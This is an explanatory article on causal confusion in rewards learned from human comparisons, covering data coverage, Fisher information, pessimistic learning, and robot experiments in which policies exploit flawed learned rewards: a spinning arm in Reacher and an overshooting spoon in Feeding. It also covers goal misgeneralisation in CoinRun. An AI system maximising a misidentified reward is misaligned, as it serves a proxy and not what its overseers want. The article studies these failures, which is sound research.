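# Data coverage and active querying as remedies for causal confusion in learned rewards

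## How does a learned reward pick up the wrong feature?

Causal confusion in a learned reward happens when a model fitted to people's judgements of behaviour scores behaviour by a feature that merely accompanies what those people care about. Data coverage and active querying are two remedies. Better coverage means that people judge a wider range of behaviour. Active querying means choosing the next question by how much the model should learn from the answer. Both apply to reward learning from comparisons, which is used for both robots and chatbots.

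Rewards are learned from human judgements because many goals are easier to recognise than to write down. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, so somebody has to supply a number that scores each thing the system does. An arcade game already has a score, but cleaning a table or scrambling an egg does not. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used those two chores in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to explain why they asked people to compare behaviour instead. Their raters watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip, usually within five seconds. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) recount in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* how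 the same procedure, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, became the main way to finetune large language models.

### From comparisons to a reward

A trajectory, written $\tau$, is a sequence of states and actions. For a robot arm, it records the arm's position and how its motors pushed at each moment. For a language model, it is a prompt and its response. A rater compares two trajectories and marks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a function (these days a neural network) that scores behaviour. They then train a policy, the rule by which the system picks its actions, to score as high as it can, so the raters' judgments affect the policy only through the reward model.

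The usual link between scores and marks is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns pairwise contests into ratings. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, apply it to trajectories. In a compact notation it reads

$$\Pr(B \text{ beats } A) = \frac{e^{R_B}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}, \qquad R_B = \sum_{(s,a)\in\tau_B} r(s,a).$$

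The left side is the probability that the rater prefers trajectory B to trajectory A. The function $r(s,a)$ gives the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the total rewards along each trajectory. Powers of the constant $e$ (about 2.718) are always positive, so the fraction lies between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the gap between the two totals. Equal totals give even odds, a one-point lead gives B a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives 88 per cent. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts who will win. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a study with a simulated robot arm, still uses the formula in one of its two ways of fitting the reward.

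Fitting means choosing the reward model under which the raters' answers were most probable. The quantity to maximise is called the likelihood:

$$L(\theta) = \prod_{(i,j)\in D} \frac{e^{R_j(\theta)}}{e^{R_i(\theta)} + e^{R_j(\theta)}}.$$

$\theta$ is the network's adjustable numbers, and $R_i(\theta)$ is the total reward the network gives trajectory $i$ with those numbers. $D$ is the set of comparisons, and each entry $(i,j)$ records that a rater preferred trajectory $j$ to trajectory $i$. The product multiplies the probabilities of all the answers.

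Only gaps in reward enter the formula, so the answers cannot fix the reward's absolute level. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that for a language model, adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the likelihood unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless because it never changes which of two responses to a prompt gets the higher reward. The harmful ambiguity is that any function that scores the winners above the losers by the right margins fits the data equally well, whatever feature it uses.

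Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give a bare case. A robot arm should pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the rater always prefers the large red one. Size is the causal feature, meaning a property that changes the rater's judgement when it alone changes. Colour is a correlate: it accompanies size in the data and has no effect on the judgement. A reward model that scores by colour gets every training answer right, then ranks a small red box above a large blue one. Causal confusion is this reliance on a correlate, in place of the causal feature or in addition to it. (The term comes from research on imitation learning.)

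Tien and colleagues call a learned reward misidentified when it has low error on comparisons held out from training, but a policy that maximises it behaves poorly by the true standard. Causal confusion is a mechanism that can produce this outcome, but neither guarantees the other. A confused reward does no damage if the policy never reaches a situation in which the correlate and the causal feature diverge. A reward can also be misidentified for other reasons, such as the model's inputs omitting something that the raters could see.

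### The feeding robot

In one of the tasks Tien and colleagues studied, a simulated robot feeds a patient with a spoon. They knew the true reward because they produced the preference labels with a fixed formula instead of human raters. This reward rises as the spoon nears the mouth, and it also depends on food eaten and spilled, effort, and force on the patient. The researchers generated trajectories by mixing random actions into a policy that could already do the task. Most of the trajectories approach the mouth from the front, and few, if any, of the successful ones take the spoon behind the head.

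The trouble shows up even if one drops everything except distance and lets the spoon move along a single line. Let $d$ be the distance still to go: positive in front of the face, zero at the mouth, negative behind it. The rater cares about absolute distance, so the true score is $-|d|$. The reward model ended up close to signed distance, $-d$. With illustrative numbers:

| Where the spoon is | Score by absolute distance | Score by signed distance |
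|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | +20 |

The two scores are equal in front of the face, so their totals are equal along any trajectory that stays there. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore gives the same probabilities for both functions when it compares such trajectories. The likelihood is the same for both functions, however many comparisons between such trajectories the raters answer.

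Two settings of a model's parameters can both do well on the training data and differ elsewhere. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) write that which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (the kinds of function it fits most readily) and on chance, such as the random starting point. Signed distance is a straight line in the coordinate that the network receives, while absolute distance needs a bend at the mouth. This difference may well have led the network to learn signed distance, though Tien and colleagues themselves point to the lopsided data.

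### Why the held-out test misses it

Testing on held-out data catches a model that has memorised its training examples, but not the feeding robot's error. The held-out accuracy of two reward functions can differ by no more than the share of held-out pairs they rank differently. The held-out trajectories come from the same source as the training trajectories, so very few go behind the head, and that share is close to zero. A larger test set would estimate the share more precisely but not increase it. In the feeding task, the learned reward ranked 97.6 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, yet the policy trained on it did far worse than a policy trained on the true reward.

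Tests can miss the same problem in reward models trained on text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built training sets from UltraFeedback, a collection of language-model responses scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and varied the correlation between the two scores from 0 to 0.9. They labelled preferences with a fixed rule that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following the rest. As the correlation rose, accuracy fell from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent on fresh pairs with the same correlation as the training set, and from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent on pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. A developer who tested only on the first kind of pair would have seen a loss of less than two points. Correlated training data cannot be the whole explanation, however, because about half of the final ten-point gap between the two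 kinds of pair was already present at zero correlation.

Outside an experiment, developers also have no true reward to check the learned one against. They mostly find out whether the reward model picked up the wrong feature by training a policy on it and looking at what the policy does, which Casper and colleagues describe as expensive and noisy.

### Why optimisation finds it

Developers fit a reward model to the states in their data, but then use it to score a policy on the states the policy's own actions reach. The learning algorithm keeps any changes to the policy that raise its score.

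If the spoon starts 30 cm in front of the mouth, every centimetre towards the mouth raises both scores, so early in training the robot improves by either standard. The true score peaks at the mouth, but the signed score keeps rising beyond it. A policy that overshoots by a centimetre therefore earns more than one that stops at the mouth, and the algorithm reinforces longer and longer overshoots until the arm can reach no further or another term in the reward outweighs the gain. Tien and colleagues found that the trained network's score kept rising at a nearly constant rate with the spoon's position, whereas a correct reward would have started falling as soon as the arm passed behind the head.

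In general, a search for the highest learned score will favour behaviour that the reward model overestimates. Raters' answers have already corrected the large overestimates where comparisons are plentiful, so those that remain lie outside the data. Casper and colleagues observe that a reward model tends to be inaccurate off its training distribution, which is "precisely where the policy will learn to go". A feature that misleads on almost none of the pairs in the dataset can therefore determine nearly everything the finished policy does.

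### A wrong feature, or a wrong function of the right one

The red box and the feeding robot illustrate different mistakes. Colour is irrelevant to whether a box will hold toys. In the feeding task, the spoon's position relative to the mouth is directly relevant to what the rater wants, but the reward model fitted the wrong function to it.

Reacher, another task in the experiments of Tien and colleagues, is a similar case to the red box. An arm with two joints should bring its tip to a target, and the true reward depends only on the tip's distance from the target and the effort used. In the training data, faster joint movement happened to go with slightly higher reward, so the reward model put a small positive weight on joint speed. That small weight was enough to produce a policy that folds the arm and spins it, because the arm can spin much faster than it ever did in the data.

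In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) describe this error using two features that are highly correlated in the data, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The true reward depends on $z_1$ and not on $z_2$, but the fitted model treats $z_2$ as if it affected the reward. In one of their test worlds, an agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water, which ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agents all walk straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success, and a reward model can come to favour standing still anywhere. For chatbots, the usual spurious features are the length and style of a response, which *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives as examples.

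The distinction matters in practice because a developer who knows that a feature is irrelevant can delete it from the model's input. Deletion helped a great deal in Reacher, but it did not help the feeding robot, whose reward model needs the spoon's position. The distinction is not entirely sharp, since one could call signed distance a correlate of absolute distance, and then the feeding robot would fit the definition of causal confusion as well as the red box does.

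### Goal misgeneralisation

In all of these cases the reward is at fault, whereas in goal misgeneralisation the reward is correct and the policy still learns the wrong goal from it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it crosses a level full of obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

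Shah and colleagues report a starker case, in which an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the agent was paired with a partner that took a wrong order, it kept following, even though it was collecting negative rewards and its observations included them.

Scoring the bad behaviour with the reward that trained the policy shows whether the reward or the policy is at fault. In CoinRun, running past the coin earns nothing, so the reward is sound and the policy is at fault. For the feeding robot, Tien and colleagues compared a policy trained on the learned reward with one trained on the true reward. The learned reward gave the first policy a higher score even though it performed worse, so reinforcement learning had successfully optimized the wrong reward.

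The two failures need different repairs. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the policy's failure by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, which changed the policy's environment and required nothing from raters. Training the policy in more varied environments would not fix a faulty reward, which needs different comparisons or different information from the raters.

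One system can have both problems, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes of misspecified and misgeneralised goals in general. Both arise when two explanations agree throughout training but diverge afterwards. Even flawless comparisons would protect only the reward, and a policy trained on a perfect reward can still learn the wrong goal.

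## Why does the spread of trajectories decide what can be learned?

A rater's choice between two trajectories helps show which of two features matters more to the rater only when each trajectory is better on a different feature. If one trajectory is better on both, the rater will pick it whichever feature matters more. The range of trajectories that developers show raters therefore limits what a reward model can learn, however many answers the raters give.

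### Two features that usually agree

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar work through a case with two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, which could be a response's truthfulness and how well it follows instructions. The true reward is a weighted average,

$$r = a z_1 + (1-a) z_2, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1,$$

and the learner has to find the weight $a$. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the first response's lead over the second on each feature. If the rater always prefers the response with the higher reward, the first response wins exactly when

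$$a\,\delta_1 + (1-a)\,\delta_2 > 0.$$

If the first response leads on both criteria, it wins for every allowed value of $a$, and if it trails on both, it always loses. The winner depends on $a$ only when the first response leads on one criterion and trails on the other. Suppose it is 2 points ahead on truthfulness and 1 point behind on instructions. It wins if $2a > 1-a$, or $a > \tfrac13$. A vote for the first response rules out every weight below one third, and a vote for the second rules out every weight above it. Each such pair gives a bound on $a$, and with enough of them the learner can narrow $a$ to a small interval.

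Opposed pairs become scarce as the correlation $\rho$ between the two leads rises. If the leads follow a normal distribution with equal spread, the share of opposed pairs is

$$\frac12 - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

The arcsine comes from the geometry of the pairs, which form a tilted oval cloud when plotted on a plane. Stretching the oval into a circle turns each quadrant into a wedge. Because the cloud is now round, each wedge's share of the pairs is its angle divided by a full turn. The two opposed wedges narrow as the correlation rises. Of 1,000 comparisons, about 500 help to find $a$ at zero correlation, 295 at 0.6, 144 at 0.9 and none at 1.

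The scarcity of opposed pairs, in which the two features favour different trajectories, also makes mistakes harder to detect with a held-out test. For example, if the true weights are one quarter and three quarters and a model swaps them, it ranks about 30 per cent of pairs wrongly when the features are uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.9 it ranks only about 7 per cent wrongly, although it still fails on half of the opposed pairs.

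Restricting $a$ to between 0 and 1 builds in the knowledge that raters dislike neither feature. A learner without that knowledge could get some help from pairs in which one response leads on both features by different amounts, since a rater who disliked one feature might choose the response that is behind on both.

### Any number of features

Real raters are inconsistent, and behaviour has more than two features. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of many features, with the weights collected in a vector $\theta$. Let $x_i$ be the vector of differences between the two trajectories in comparison $i$, one entry per feature. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability $p_i$ that the rater prefers the first trajectory depends only on the weighted sum $\theta \cdot x_i$. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the resulting Fisher information, a standard measure of how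 precisely data determine a set of parameters:

$$\mathcal{I}(\theta) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, x_i x_i^\top.$$

The outer product $x_i x_i^\top$ is a square table of the products of every two entries in $x_i$. To see what the sum contains, pick any change of weights $v$, such as "more weight on size and equally less on colour". The information about that change is

$$v^\top \mathcal{I}(\theta)\, v = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,(v \cdot x_i)^2.$$

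A comparison gives no information about the weights along $v$ if $v \cdot x_i = 0$. If this holds for every comparison, moving the weights along $v$ doesn't change the probability of any answer, so the likelihood is flat in that direction. In the toy-box example, a large red box is always compared with a small blue one, so with suitable units the difference in size and redness is always $(1, 1)$. Moving the weights along $(1, -1)$ then doesn't affect the likelihood, so weights of $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and even $(3, -2)$, under which the rater dislikes red, all fit the answers equally well.

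The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ measures how unpredictable the rater's answer is. It is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when the rater would prefer one trajectory 99 times in 100. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which gives little insight into either player. The most informative comparisons therefore involve trajectories that differ a lot in their features but leave the rater nearly undecided.

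For two features whose differences have unit variance and correlation $\rho$, the average outer product is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \rho \\ \rho & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If we ignore the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$, the information about raising both weights together is proportional to $1+\rho$, and the information about shifting weight from one feature to the other is proportional to $1-\rho$. Correlated data therefore make it slightly easier to learn how much raters like the two features combined, but much harder to learn which feature accounts for that preference.

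| Correlation | Opposed pairs per 1,000 | Information about the split | Data needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1.0 | 1× |
| 0.3 | 403 | 0.7 | 1.4× |
| 0.6 | 295 | 0.4 | 2.5× |
| 0.9 | 144 | 0.1 | 10× |
| 0.99 | 45 | 0.01 | 100× |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No amount is enough |

When the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, the number of opposed pairs falls by a factor of about 3.5, but the information falls by a factor of ten because the remaining pairs are only slightly opposed and a noisy rater decides them almost by chance. A perfectly consistent rater would still reveal the direction of each small difference, so the learner would need only about 3.5 times as much data.

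For trajectories, the relevant features are totals over the whole sequence, as in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023). Suppose one run of a robot arm is fast at the start and another is fast at the end, but their joint speeds add up to the same total. Comparing them gives no information about the weight on speed, even though speed varies widely within each run.

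Pairing the same trajectories in new ways also has a limit. Ten trajectories make 45 pairs, but the differences between their features span at most nine independent directions. Asking about all 45 pairs reduces the noise in those directions, but adding a tenth direction requires another trajectory with a new combination of features.

### What has to hold for the answers to identify the reward

The formulas so far assume a linear reward with known features. Without assuming linearity, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ask when it is possible to infer how raters would judge a pair they haven't seen. They use a framework used for drug trials, in which the prompt and its two responses are the treatment and the rater's choice is the outcome. Each rater would give some answer to every possible comparison, but the developers see only the answers to the comparisons they present.

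Four assumptions are enough to recover the missing answers on average:

| Assumption | What it requires | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The recorded answer is the one the rater would give to exactly that comparison | If the screen cuts off long responses, the answers concern different texts from those in the dataset |
| Unconfoundedness | Which comparisons a rater sees is unrelated to how that rater would judge them | If raters write their own prompts, differences between raters can look like effects of the text |
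| Latent sufficiency | A set of underlying features captures everything in the text that affects the reward | The model credits a missing feature's effect to whatever accompanies it |
| Latent positivity | Every combination of those features has some chance of appearing | For an absent combination there are no answers to average, so the model has to extrapolate |

Under these assumptions,

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x; y, y')] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid z^X, z^T, z'^T].$$

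The left side is the probability that a rater would prefer response $y$ to response $y'$ if asked to compare them for prompt $x$. The right side is the average of the recorded answers, $L$, among comparisons with the same underlying features. The prompt's features, such as its topic, are $z^X$, and the features of the two responses are $z^T$ and $z'^T$.

The positivity assumption applies to latent features because it could never hold for whole texts. Almost every response a policy will produce is absent from the training data, so a learner can generalise only if responses share a manageable set of features. The result takes the mapping from text to features as given, but in practice the reward model also has to learn that mapping from the same correlated examples.

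The condition includes the prompt's features because raters may want different things in different tasks. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, the ideal summary is more concise than the ideal piece of creative writing. Conciseness therefore has to vary within each kind of task, and a dataset with both short and long responses could still lack coverage if all the short ones were summaries and all the long ones were stories.

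Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. A learner that knows more about the form of the reward can learn from fewer combinations. Suppose boxes come in two sizes and two colours, and size and colour contribute separately to the reward. Comparing a large red box with a small red one gives the effect of size, and comparing a large red box with a large blue one gives the effect of colour. The learner can then score a small blue box that never appeared. But its scores for unseen cases may be wrong if the reward doesn't have the assumed form. For instance, a straight line fitted to the feeding robot's reward in front of the face is wrong behind the head.

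### Rare combinations and absent ones

Comparisons alone cannot separate two perfectly correlated features, but they can separate strongly correlated ones if there is enough data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make this distinction with the example of responses that are both complete and succinct, which are rare because completeness usually takes space. If such responses appear at all, a large enough dataset will include plenty of them. The distinction is less clear for a developer with a fixed budget, since a combination that appears once in a million comparisons satisfies latent positivity but is still too rare to collect in useful numbers.

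More data of the same kind may fail to help even when the correlation is imperfect. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) studied methods such as direct preference optimisation, which fits a language model to the comparisons without training a separate reward model. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) summarise the finding that, for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features (up to a normalising term), reliance on a correlate can persist with unlimited data. They name two sources of this reliance. Winning responses may have more of the correlate on average, or differences in the correlate may go along with differences in the causal feature and so also predict the winner. Both are properties of the distribution that the comparisons come from, so a larger sample from it preserves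 them.

This seems to contradict the table above, where a finite amount of data is enough for any correlation below 1. The two can be reconciled by their different assumptions about how well the model matches the raters. Zhu and colleagues prove that if raters' answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward that the model can represent, the true reward minimises the expected loss. For a linear reward whose features vary in every direction, no other weights do as well, so with unlimited data the correlate's weight goes to zero. Moya and colleagues assume only that the preference depends on the causal features, so raters may use those features in a way that the model cannot reproduce.

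Imperfect measurement is one way this can happen. Suppose the model perceives the causal feature with some random error, whose variance is a fraction $s$ of the feature's own variance, while it perceives the correlate exactly. With normally distributed features, the fitted weight on the correlate, as a multiple of the weight on the causal feature, tends to

$$\frac{\rho\, s}{1-\rho^2}.$$

If $s$ is one quarter, the ratio is 0 at zero correlation, 0.23 at 0.6 and 1.18 at 0.9. At 0.9, the model gives the irrelevant feature more weight than the relevant one, because the irrelevant feature helps predict what the model failed to detect in the relevant one. The ratio does not depend on the number of comparisons, so a larger sample with the same correlation will not reduce it. Only better perception or a lower correlation will, and wider coverage helps by lowering the correlation.

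Hwang and colleagues found that as the number of comparisons rose from 200 to 2,000, standard reward models improved only marginally and soon stopped improving. They attribute this to the added samples reinforcing the spurious feature.

### The cost in a language-model dataset

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback to measure how much correlation between qualities of a response harms reward learning on real text. They drew four training sets of 15,000 response pairs from one large pool, and varied how strongly the two responses' gap in truthfulness correlated with their gap in instruction-following. They passed every response through Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, without altering it. A small network then learned to turn the resulting representation into a reward, without access to the truthfulness and instruction-following scores. They trained each reward model from three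 random starting points.

They tested each model on 15,000 unseen pairs with the same correlation between the gaps as in training, and on 15,000 opposed pairs with a correlation of −0.8.

| Training correlation | Accuracy on similar pairs (%) | Accuracy on opposed pairs (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3 | 64.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 68.3 | 62.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.6 | 67.8 | 59.7 | 8.1 |
| 0.9 | 67.6 | 57.8 | 9.8 |

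The 0.6 row is the closest to ordinary practice, because the correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63. A developer who used the dataset unmodified could expect a model to get about 60 per cent of opposed pairs right, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

Part of the difference in the last column exists even at zero correlation, because two features' contributions to the reward partly cancel when they point opposite ways. With the experiment's weights of one quarter and three quarters, and uncorrelated, normally distributed gaps, the typical difference in reward between two responses is about a third smaller in opposed pairs than in pairs where the features agree. Some opposed pairs cancel exactly, such as a 3-point lead in truthfulness against a 1-point deficit in instruction-following, and the researchers labelled these ties at random. The 6.7-point fall within the opposed-pairs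 column is therefore a fairer measure of the effect of correlation.

That fall is unlikely to come from having too few opposed pairs to estimate one weight. By the arcsine formula, a training set with a correlation of 0.9 would contain more than 2,000 opposed pairs. If the model had received the two scores directly, noise-free answers to that many pairs would have determined $a$ to within about a thousandth. The network had the much harder task of discovering truthfulness and instruction-following in a general-purpose representation of text.

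Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the lost accuracy as a statistical problem that would disappear with unlimited data. But if the network detects one feature less well than the other, part of the loss could remain at any sample size. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because every training set had 15,000 pairs. Enlarging the dataset while holding the correlation at 0.9 would test this directly.

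### Which behaviour needs coverage?

Developers want a reward model in order to train a good policy, and for that purpose they may not need every weight to be accurate. Zhu and colleagues work out which errors matter when the reward is linear. They describe the spread of the data by the average outer product, $\Sigma = \frac1n \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. With high probability, the error in the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ satisfies

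$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)^\top\, \Sigma\, (\hat\theta-\theta^\star)} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\epsilon)}{\gamma^2 n}}.$$

Here $\theta^\star$ is the true set of weights, $d$ is the number of features, $\epsilon$ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and $C$ is a constant. $\gamma$ is smaller when rewards can differ widely, because answers are then more predictable and less informative. Multiplying by $\Sigma$ on the left discounts errors in directions in which the data barely vary, so the guarantee can hold even when the weights are badly wrong in those directions.

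A policy that simply maximises the fitted reward can run straight into such an error. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four actions and two features that matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1:

| Action | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The rater compares B with C once and A with B in every other comparison. Although C is much better than B, a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry formula will choose B over C about 27 per cent of the time. If the rater chooses B, the fitted reward gives the first feature a positive weight, and the learner picks A or B, losing at least one point compared with D. More comparisons between A and B cannot correct the mistake, because A and B are equal on the first feature. The average loss stays above 0.1 for any number of comparisons.

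A pessimistic learner avoids this failure by working out a range of plausible values for each policy and choosing the policy whose range has the highest lower end. Only one comparison bears on the first feature, so the range for its weight is wide. If the ranges contain the true values, the lower ends for A and B are at most −0.9 and −1. The rater never sees action D, but D differs from C exactly as A differs from B, and the data contain many comparisons of A with B. The lower end for D therefore approaches 0.1, and with enough data the learner chooses D. In simulations of this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeated 100 times at each size, the pessimistic learner's loss shrank towards zero while the ordinary learner's did not.

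A short calculation shows why pessimism works in general. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy $\pi$ and $\underline{J}(\pi)$ its lower end. If $\pi^\star$ is the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the one the learner chooses, then

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^\star)-\underline{J}(\pi^\star)\big] + \big[\underline{J}(\pi^\star)-\underline{J}(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\underline{J}(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

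The second bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ has the highest lower end. The third is at most zero because a lower end lies below the true value. The loss is therefore at most the first bracket, which is the amount by which the learner underrates the best policy. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), pessimism means the data need to cover only a single good policy rather than all policies.

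Zhu and colleagues' bound on the loss multiplies the error term above by a coverage term,

$$\left\| \Sigma^{-1/2}\,(\bar\phi_{\pi^\star} - v) \right\|,$$

where $\bar\phi_{\pi^\star}$ holds the average features of the best policy's behaviour and $v$ is a reference point, such as the most common features in the data. The term is large if getting from the reference to the best policy means moving in a direction that the comparisons seldom vary. Take again two features with a correlation of 0.9. If the best policy is one unit higher than the reference on both, the term is about 1.0. If it is one unit higher on the first and one unit lower on the second, the term is about 4.5. In uncorrelated data it would be 1.4 in both cases. The same dataset can thus be adequate for one goal and poor for another. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this dependence by more than a constant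 factor in the worst case.

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends coverage to nonlinear rewards. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) gives the measure for language models. For every alternative reward function that the model could represent, it takes the amount by which that function underestimates the target policy's advantage over a baseline, and divides it by the function's typical disagreement with the true reward on the data. Coverage is poor if some alternative matches the true reward on nearly all the comparisons but greatly underestimates the target policy's advantage.

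By this standard, the simplified feeding task has better coverage than it seems to. Signed distance and absolute distance match all the way to the mouth, so signed distance does not underrate a policy that stops there. The data don't cover overshooting, but a pessimistic learner can do without that coverage. If it kept both functions as candidates, it would score any overshoot by the lower of the two scores, which comes from absolute distance, and so would stop at the mouth.

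Training a neural network produces one reward function, without identifying the others that would have fitted the data equally well. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks, and for nonlinear rewards their error bound contains a term that does not shrink with more data. Developers instead rely on approximations, such as penalising a language model for moving far from its original behaviour. This keeps the model closer to behaviour that the data cover, but also discourages better behaviour that they don't cover.

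## What happened when robots optimised rewards learned from narrow data?

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) report the main experiments on this question in *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, an early version of their paper on the feeding robot. In three simulated tasks, a policy trained on the learned reward did much worse than one trained on the true reward, even though the learned reward ranked over 90% of held-out pairs correctly.

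### Three tasks with a known reward

The three tasks are Feeding, Itch Scratching and Reacher, with its spinning arm. In Itch Scratching, a robot arm has to find a randomly placed spot on a person's arm and scratch it repeatedly. A touch counts as a scratch only if the tool lands near the spot, has moved far enough since its last contact and doesn't press too hard.

For each task, the researchers first trained an expert policy on the true reward. They then recorded it at six noise levels, with the policy taking random actions 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the time. They used the true reward to pick the better trajectory in every pair and fitted a neural network to these preferences. They then trained a new policy on the network's reward for a million steps. For comparison, they trained another policy on the true reward, and they averaged the results over three runs.

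This set-up leaves few other explanations for a failure. The labels contained no mistakes, the network's inputs included everything needed to work out the true reward, and reinforcement learning did well on each task when it had the true reward. With the largest training set, the results were:

| Task | Held-out pairs ranked correctly (%) | Success with learned reward (%) | Success with true reward (%) |
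|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

In every task, the worse policy scored higher on the learned reward. In Reacher, the spinning arm scored 45.0 and the competent arm 3.4. The same was true for both smaller training sets, so in all nine cases reinforcement learning had found a policy that scored higher on the learned reward than the better policy did.

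The held-out accuracy is also weaker evidence than the size of the test suggests. The test had 1,770 pairs, but they came from only 60 trajectories, each of which appeared in 59 pairs. If a single test trajectory had taken the spoon behind the head, a reward model could have ranked it wrongly against all the others and still scored 96.7 per cent.

### Which gaps led to which failures?

To find out what the reward models had learned, Tien and colleagues plotted how steeply the learned reward changed with each input at every moment of a trajectory. They also plotted how widely each input ranged. Both plots are necessary because an input with a small slope can still change the reward a lot if the policy can push that input far enough. A slope of 0.01 adds 0.05 to the reward when joint speed rises by 5 units, but 1 when it rises by 100.

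This is how the researchers traced the spinning in Reacher to the small positive weight on joint speed. The learned reward also favoured torque at the second joint, whereas the true reward penalises effort. The researchers report a third error, that the reward rose with the vertical gap between fingertip and target, but this is harder to judge from a slope. When the fingertip is below the target, the gap is negative and increasing it towards zero brings the two together, so a correct reward would also have a positive slope.

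The Reacher data therefore lacked trajectories in which the arm moves fast and fails. Random actions are poor at producing these because random pushes mostly cancel out. A frictionless joint that can gain up to one unit of speed per step in either direction reaches a speed of 50 after 50 full pushes in the same direction, but typically only about 4 after 50 random ones, so even the noisiest trajectories would rarely contain a fast spin.

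The same reasoning applies to the spoon. Jittery motion rarely carries it past the head, and the expert policy steers the spoon back towards the mouth whenever it chooses the action. A spoon that overshoots may still deliver food as it passes the mouth, which could be why the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts.

In Itch Scratching, the learned reward gave too much weight to the commands for two of the arm's joints. The resulting policy kept the tool near the itch while turning the last section of the arm in a circle. Those joints may have moved similarly during successful scratching, and the data may have had few trajectories with the same motion but no scratching. The plots are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. The slopes also stayed nearly constant over time, although whether a movement helps depends on where the tool is and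 where it last touched.

All three accounts start from the failure and trace it back to a gap in the data. They don't show that filling the gap would have prevented the failure, and the problem persisted in a later experiment when the researchers added comparisons of the policy's own behaviour.

### More comparisons without a wider spread

The three training sets differed greatly in size, but all came from the same mixture of expert and random actions.

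| Trajectories | Comparisons | Reacher success (%) | Feeding success (%) | Itch Scratching success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 780 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| 120 | 7,140 | 5.3 | 43.7 | 0.3 |
| 324 | 52,326 | 10.0 | 60.3 | 1.3 |

The number of comparisons rose 67-fold from the smallest set to the largest, while the number of trajectories rose only eightfold. The increase in trajectories is the better guide to how much more the reward model could learn. Since the labels had no errors and covered every pair, they amount to a ranking of the trajectories. In the largest set, which had 324 trajectories, the 323 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking imply the results of the other 52,003. Those other comparisons can still influence training, because every pair adds a factor to the likelihood, but they add no information about what the rater prefers.

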